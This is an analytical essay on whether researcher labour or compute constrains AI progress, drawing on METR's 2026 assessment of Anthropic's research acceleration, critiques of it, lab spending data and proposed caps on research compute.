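In spring 2026 Meta said it would lay off 10 percent of its workforce to free up cash while it invested heavily in data centres, according to the Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. Microsoft offered voluntary redundancy to about 7 percent of its staff. Both companies were moving money from people to chips, which suggests they expected to gain more from an extra dollar spent on data centres than from one spent on staff.

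But most of Meta's employees don't do AI research, and its data centres also run its social networks and advertising. A company can have too many people in marketing and still have too few good researchers. The cuts came less than a year after Meta's reported $100 million offers, so it was not treating all staff as equally dispensable.

The rental price of an H100 chip had also risen by about 30 percent since November 2025. If people and chips are complements, a laboratory should respond to such a rise by spending a larger share of its budget on chips. Meta did this, but it also expected demand for AI to grow, so its spending is not clear evidence that people and chips are complements.

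### How freely laboratories can choose

The argument from budgets assumes that a laboratory can adjust both inputs whenever their prices or usefulness change, but Anthropic can't do this with chips because it buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The compute it used in early 2026 therefore partly reflected what it had expected in late 2024 or early 2025, before AI agents wrote most of its code. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that some of its contracts run into the 2030s, and that it has to pay for many of them whether or not it uses the chips. Once Anthropic has signed such a contract, using a chip for research costs it only what the chip could have earned elsewhere.

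Anthropic had enough money to buy more computing capacity, with about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June 2026. But according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), Amazon, Google and Microsoft have been unwilling to sell it all the capacity it needs, partly because they increasingly see it as a competitor. If a company can't buy as many chips as it wants at the going price, the last dollar it spends on compute adds more than the last dollar it spends on pay. Compute is then the binding constraint in the dollar sense, and the company's chip bill understates how much compute matters.

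Anthropic could still get more chips by paying extra. Its compute bill reached $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including, Sacra reports, $5 billion for more expensive short-term capacity. Personnel costs fell slightly over the same three months. Staff's share of combined spending on personnel and all compute fell from 26 percent in the first half of the year to 15 percent in the third quarter. The usefulness of researchers can't have changed that much so quickly. The company was buying capacity at high prices while customer demand exceeded its supply, so a single quarter's accounts are a poor guide to how much compute and researchers each contribute to research.

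Pay in shares, already a weak point in Whitfill and Wu's wage data, is hard to measure here too. At $83 a share, Anthropic's outstanding options and stock awards were worth about $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million per employee, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*. Employees could exercise the options for an average of $2.91 a share. Anthropic promised the shares when they were worth far less, so it did not decide to pay its staff $44 million each, and neither the old value nor the new one shows what it expected the shares to cost.

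Rivalry can inflate spending on both chips and staff. Dai said of the leading laboratories that "no one wants to be second to AGI", meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. If being first is worth a great deal, a laboratory should spend more on both, and the ratio between them needn't change. The ratio becomes misleading when a company spends on one of them for prestige, as when it wants to own the largest data centre or hire a famous scientist from a competitor. xAI has been unable to use one of its two giant data centres, which suggests that companies sometimes buy more chips than their research needs.

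Slow hiring would bias the figures in the opposite direction from a shortage of chips. In the online discussion of Whitfill and Wu's study, one participant guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make it 1.5 times as productive, while doubling its chips would make it 1.18 times as productive. Those guesses give labour about 2.5 times the weight of compute. The same person estimated that Anthropic spends only about 0.28 times as much on wages as on research compute. If both estimates were right, a dollar spent on hiring would add about nine times as much to productivity as a dollar spent on chips.

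The participant concluded that something was wrong with the assumptions, and suspected that the main cost of hiring may be training and managing new staff, not their pay. Whitfill and Wu agreed that the costs of growing quickly could bias their estimate. Those costs would have to be enormous to explain a ninefold gap on their own. In the invented laboratory that had to raise everyone's pay to attract ten recruits, each recruit cost about six times the new salary, not counting training.

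## What happened when AI added research labour

Budgets and growth rates are poor evidence of which input is scarcer, because laboratories have nearly always added staff and chips together. Since late 2025 they have been able to add labour without hiring. AI agents write code, start experiments and monitor training runs, and a laboratory can add agents far faster than it can recruit and train people. Progress should have sped up if research labour was scarce, but if laboratories already had more good ideas than their chips could test, the agents should mainly have added to the experiments waiting to run.

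The addition of AI agents to research is the closest thing to a test of the two views, but it is far from a controlled experiment. No laboratory kept its chips fixed while adding agents, and there was no similar laboratory without agents for comparison. The agents also run on chips that could otherwise have run experiments.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR study its internal records from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR wanted to know whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. It saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcount, staff surveys and notes on which employees had contributed to which advances. It also interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.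 METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and easily graded answers. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to extracts that Zvi Mowshowitz published in his newsletter, thezvi.

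Some of the evidence comes from trends in test scores. METR compared how steeply scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. It could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by using the day most Anthropic employees got access to them. The Indian Express reports that three of these models were new and that their training runs ended between July and October. Anthropic had earlier estimated an acceleration of about 1.7 times. Adding the new models raised the estimate to 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

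That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. METR had to assume how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Under other assumptions, the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly before late 2025 and then caught up, in which case part of the acceleration was a return to the industry's normal pace. They may also have been less tuned to the tests than competitors' models.

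Outsiders can't check most of the rest. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that material had been redacted and that its conclusions depended on that material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

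Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August its public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, a threshold at which the company had promised stronger security. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it has crossed its threshold, according to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. The agreement gives the estimates some support, because a company that has promised costly precautions has a reason to find that it is still below the threshold. But both estimates rest on the same data, so neither independently confirms the other.

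### Toby Ord's lower estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the scores but draws a different line through them. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a jump in ability that doesn't repeat itself every few months. Once Ord allows for the jump, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before. (That this equals METR's figure with other laboratories' models is a coincidence.)

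In an example with invented scores, a laboratory that used to gain 15 points a year now gains 28.5, or 1.9 times its old pace. If a single large training run contributed 7.5 of those points, the other 21 amount to 1.4 times the old pace. Ord's reading therefore requires the larger run to have been worth about half a year of ordinary progress, which is not an extreme assumption.

If the change was lasting rather than a single jump, the slope should stay steep for the models after Mythos instead of becoming gentler. Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. However, three models in a few months is a small sample, and the models share much of their development.

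According to 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris also answered that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. METR said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks METR trusted a graph naively, but the public has to trust a judgement it can't examine. Someone with only the public evidence can reasonably hold that the acceleration is between 1.4 and 2.

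### Why METR credits AI

METR guesses AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had begun to scale up its training runs faster. Anthropic uses more training compute every year, but it also did so before October 2025. Growth at an unchanged rate can sustain the old pace of progress, but it doesn't explain why the pace rose.

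One employee told METR that recruitment was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. According to 80,000 Hours, METR concluded that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. Anthropic's public staff figures are consistent with that conclusion, because headcount grew roughly 2.7-fold a year both before and after September 2025. Better recruits could still have made a difference, since headcount doesn't measure their quality.

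The timing suggests that AI was the cause, because the line of scores bends around October 2025, when Claude had become good enough to write code by itself for hours. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Another had seen promising directions emerge because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude". By August 2026 Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none at the beginning of the year.

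If an experiment took two days to code and an hour to run, researchers' time was the constraint, and faster coding would immediately bring more results. These accounts fit small experiments like that well, but they give no reason to think that a run lasting several weeks on thousands of chips has become any quicker. METR also heard that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

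METR also looked for shortages that might stop the acceleration, and found no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would hold Anthropic back significantly over the next 12 months. If that is right, it counts against the compute view, under which a company with so much new labour should be running out of chips for experiments. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data arrived, and it has little confidence in its latest answer. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that answer.

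### How much labour a doubling takes

Greenblatt's weights in the simple formula are 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With these weights, METR's finding of a 1.9-fold rise in the pace of research would require a 3.2-fold rise in labour if compute stayed the same, because 3.2^0.55 is about 1.9. If both inputs rose together, each would need to rise only 1.9-fold.

"As it was" means on its earlier trend, since the growth in people and chips before October 2025 had only kept the pace steady.

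The index also rises when a laboratory trains larger models, even if its methods stay the same. Suppose that larger training runs and other sources outside the laboratory's software research provided 30 percent of the old annual gain and still add the same number of points each year. Software progress provided the other 70 percent and must now provide 160 percent of the old annual gain, so it has to be 2.3 times as fast. That would take 4.5 times the labour if experiment compute stayed on trend.

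| Pace of total progress, compared with before | Labour needed if experiment compute stays on trend | Labour and compute needed if both rise equally | Labour needed on trend compute if software must provide the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.9 | 3.2 times | 1.9 times | 4.5 times |
| 3 | 7.4 times | 3 times | 12 times |

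The amount of labour needed depends heavily on the weights. With the Gemini researcher's weight of 0.3 for labour, reaching a pace 1.9 times as fast with compute on trend would take 8.5 times the labour instead of 3.2 times.

Kwa had made nearly the same calculation in advance, in July 2026. He guessed that AI would double a laboratory's overall research output once it made each researcher about 3.5 times as productive, and that this could happen within a year or so. Greenblatt's weights give the same answer, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. At that time Anthropic still described AI's effect on its research as well short of a doubling.

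Anthropic's researchers claim that AI made them much more than three or four times as productive. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. A few months earlier, the figure for Mythos 5 had been half that. If research labour as a whole had grown 12-fold, the formula would give a pace of 3.9, about twice what METR found.

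There are good reasons to discount these polls. METR (2026), describing its own survey of AI users from May, warns that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. That same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. A researcher may also be 12 times as fast at tasks that suit an agent but still wait just as long for a training run. Some of the extra work may also be work that nobody would have done if it had taken a day.

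Greenblatt tried to define such claims precisely in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy keeping its AI tools or giving them up and having technical staff who did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. He considered a gain of that size very unlikely. He also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and has since said he was seriously wrong.

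His earlier doubts are still a problem for METR's explanation. If Anthropic doubled its pace and experiment compute stayed on trend, research labour must have been about 3.5 times what it would otherwise have been. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has to accept a smaller acceleration, look for another cause, or reject the formula.

### Tadepalli's objection

The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced that Anthropic had accelerated. He later criticised METR's argument about the cause in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), because METR had ruled out faster growth of training compute but not of experiment compute.

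He thinks a sensible laboratory would have expanded experiment compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. In the formula, an extra chip adds more when there is more labour per chip. If AI doubles research labour, an extra chip adds 46 percent more than before (2^0.55 times as much). The laboratory should then buy chips, or take them from other uses, until the last one adds only as much as it costs. If the price of chips hasn't changed, it reaches that point when it has also doubled its experiment compute.

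When labour and compute grow by the same factor, each one's share of the speedup, measured in logarithms, is proportional to its weight, so labour accounts for 55 percent and compute for 45 percent. METR attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and leaves 20 percent for other causes. If labour and compute are the only two causes of that 80 percent, AI's labour accounts for 44 percent of the acceleration and the added compute for 36 percent. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share below one half.

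This also makes the acceleration easier to believe. If AI's labour gets 44 percent of the credit for a doubled pace, research labour needs to be only about 1.7 times its trend. If AI's labour gets 80 percent, research labour would have to be 2.7 times its trend. Earlier in 2026, Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that AI made technical staff about 1.55 times as productive. That is close to 1.7, though he made the guess before the newest models came out and before he concluded that he had been too cautious.

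Tadepalli himself raises several of the weak points in his argument, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model. The price of extra compute probably rises as a laboratory uses more of it, because the chips have to come from expensive new contracts or be diverted from customers. Anthropic would then add fewer chips, and more of the credit would go to AI. But AI's share would reach 80 percent only if each doubling of compute raised the cost of the next chip about 2.5-fold.

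Anthropic's situation in 2026 makes such steep costs more plausible. Cloud companies would not sell it all the capacity it wanted, and it paid extra for short-term contracts. Each dollar of compute used to serve customers earned nearly seven dollars, so moving chips from customers to research meant giving up a lot of revenue.

Anthropic might also have reallocated its chips too slowly. Barlark reports that AI could deserve 80 percent of the credit only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. That would shock Tadepalli, who assumes that leading laboratories discuss compute allocation every month. Anthropic can move work between chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* quotes the company describing its fleet, which includes chips from several makers, as "one fungible pool of compute".

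METR's figure would also hold if labour had a larger weight, but that weight would have to be close to 0.9. AI companies' budgets suggest a weight of 0.55 or less. With the Gemini researcher's weight of 0.3, AI's labour would account for only 24 percent of the acceleration and extra compute for 56 percent.

Tadepalli has no record of how much compute Anthropic used for experiments, but the company's accounts offer a hint. Spending on compute for research, training and Anthropic's own use of Claude was about five times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives a fourfold annual rate for the company's total compute bill, which was $433 million in 2023. If research compute had been following that fourfold trend, it rose to about 25 percent above the trend, which would raise the pace of research by 11 percent,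 but Tadepalli's rule requires compute to be nearly twice the trend.

That comparison is too crude to refute him. The spending includes final training runs and the chips that run Anthropic's agents, and nobody outside the company knows how fast experiment compute alone was growing before October 2025. A laboratory might also have shifted chips from one kind of research to another without changing the total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September 2026 that laboratories report how they allocate compute, and included a first snapshot of the company's own allocation. A series of such snapshots could settle much of the argument if they separated experiments from training runs and agents.

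Part of the disagreement may only be about how to assign credit. If a bakery hires a second baker and buys a second oven so that both can work, one could credit the baker with all the extra bread, because the bakery would not have bought the oven otherwise. One could also credit the oven with part of it, because two bakers sharing an oven would have baked less. METR may have counted the extra chips as an effect of AI, a reading that Barlark says Tadepalli considers. His figure instead estimates how much of the acceleration Anthropic would have had if it had added the agents but kept its chips on trend, which is more useful for judging whether labour can replace compute.

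AI labour can also increase the supply of usable chips. Anthropic told investors that Mythos did the software work needed to run one of its models on a new type of AMD chip in about three days. Similar jobs had previously taken dozens of engineers six to twelve months. The claim covers only one step in using one model, and it comes from a company that was selling its shares. But if AI makes more kinds of chip usable, a laboratory with plenty of labour can buy from suppliers it previously had to ignore.

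### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

In a survey described in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount.

If 60 percent of a team, working with agents, would do as well as the whole team without them, the agents multiply the team's research labour by about 1.67. That is far below the 12-fold gains that Anthropic's staff reported, although OpenAI's researchers were describing different tools. Asking how many people a team could do without may be a better way to estimate the gain, because it makes people think about what they would lose.

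The two answers together imply a weight for each input. If researchers value the agents equally in both questions, losing 30 percent of the compute must hurt as much as losing 40 percent of the staff, which gives labour a weight of 0.41 and compute 0.59 in the formula. But some of the staff's work is duplicated, so a team that loses 40 percent of its people loses less than 40 percent of its effective labour. Adjusting for this with a lambda of 0.7 makes both weights 0.5.

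Both results lie between Greenblatt's weights and the Gemini researcher's. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that more labour adds nothing without more chips, because researchers who believed this would not give up almost a third of their chips to keep a tool used mainly to do more work.

The answers are still opinions about a hypothetical choice. Teams have also come to depend on agents, so losing them for three months would disrupt work in progress. This makes the agents look more valuable than they would be to a team that had never had them. Researchers may also be reluctant to trade away their colleagues.

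AI agents already take up chips that could otherwise run experiments. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. At $2 an hour per chip, $2,400 would rent 50 H100 chips for a day. OpenAI's own costs for running the agents are lower than the prices it charges customers.

### What each view expects next

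On the labour view, the acceleration should continue as models improve, because each model adds labour to developing its successor. METR considers a still faster pace a significant risk and could not rule out a large increase within six months. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Greenblatt says METR's findings make superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, seem much more likely within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Both men revised their views after reading the same METR report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

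People who think compute sets the pace can accept all of METR's measurements and still expect the gains to shrink. If AI increases research labour another tenfold while experiment compute stays on trend, the pace of research rises about 3.5-fold with Greenblatt's weights but only twofold with the Gemini researcher's. If labour and compute are complements, the pace may rise less and eventually reach a limit. Because laboratories keep adding chips as they add agents, results from the next year may not clearly show which forecast is right.

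In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden forecast what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research. They gave odds of about 60 percent that better software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Anthropic's two years of progress in one is a smaller speedup than either and still involves thousands of people and a fast-growing stock of chips, so it neither confirms nor refutes the forecast.

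The tasks that AI can't yet do may limit the pace of research, rather than computing power or staff as a whole. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes a case in which people still have to do some research tasks, and these hold back the rest. According to OpenAI's figures, its agents succeeded by themselves in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If agents did 80 percent of all research work instantly and people had to do the remaining 20 percent, a laboratory could get through at most five times as much work, however many agents it ran. Coordination could reduce that gain further.

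The agents are improving quickly on the tasks they perform unevenly, though. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* leaves open whether labour can replace compute, so on its account a forecast has to allow for both outcomes.

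The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project has proposed caps on the compute that laboratories may use for research and training. Chips above the cap could still serve customers instead of being switched off. Tadepalli thinks his result favours such caps because they would restrict compute, which contributed heavily to the acceleration.

If a cap halved experiment compute and left labour alone, research would slow by 27 percent with Greenblatt's weights, and a laboratory could make up the loss with about 1.8 times as much labour. With the Gemini researcher's weights, research would slow by 38 percent and the laboratory would need five times as much labour. Such a cap would look easy to evade if labour matters most. A cap on all research compute would be harder to evade because it would also cover the chips that run AI agents. A laboratory that had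 lost half its experiments and half its AI labour could not use one to replace the other, so this cap might work almost as well if labour matters most as it would if compute does.

Anthropic has chosen to restrict AI labour. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic also delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in this way. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so in 14 days they lose only the new model's advantage over the previous one. They would lose more in a 90-day wait. Anthropic finished three training runs between July and October, and at that pace its researchers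 would often be working with a model two generations old.

The 14-day rule would let Anthropic run a small test, comparing what its researchers achieve in the two weeks before they may use a new model with what they achieve in the weeks after. If the company held their experiment compute constant, an improvement would have to come mainly from better AI labour.
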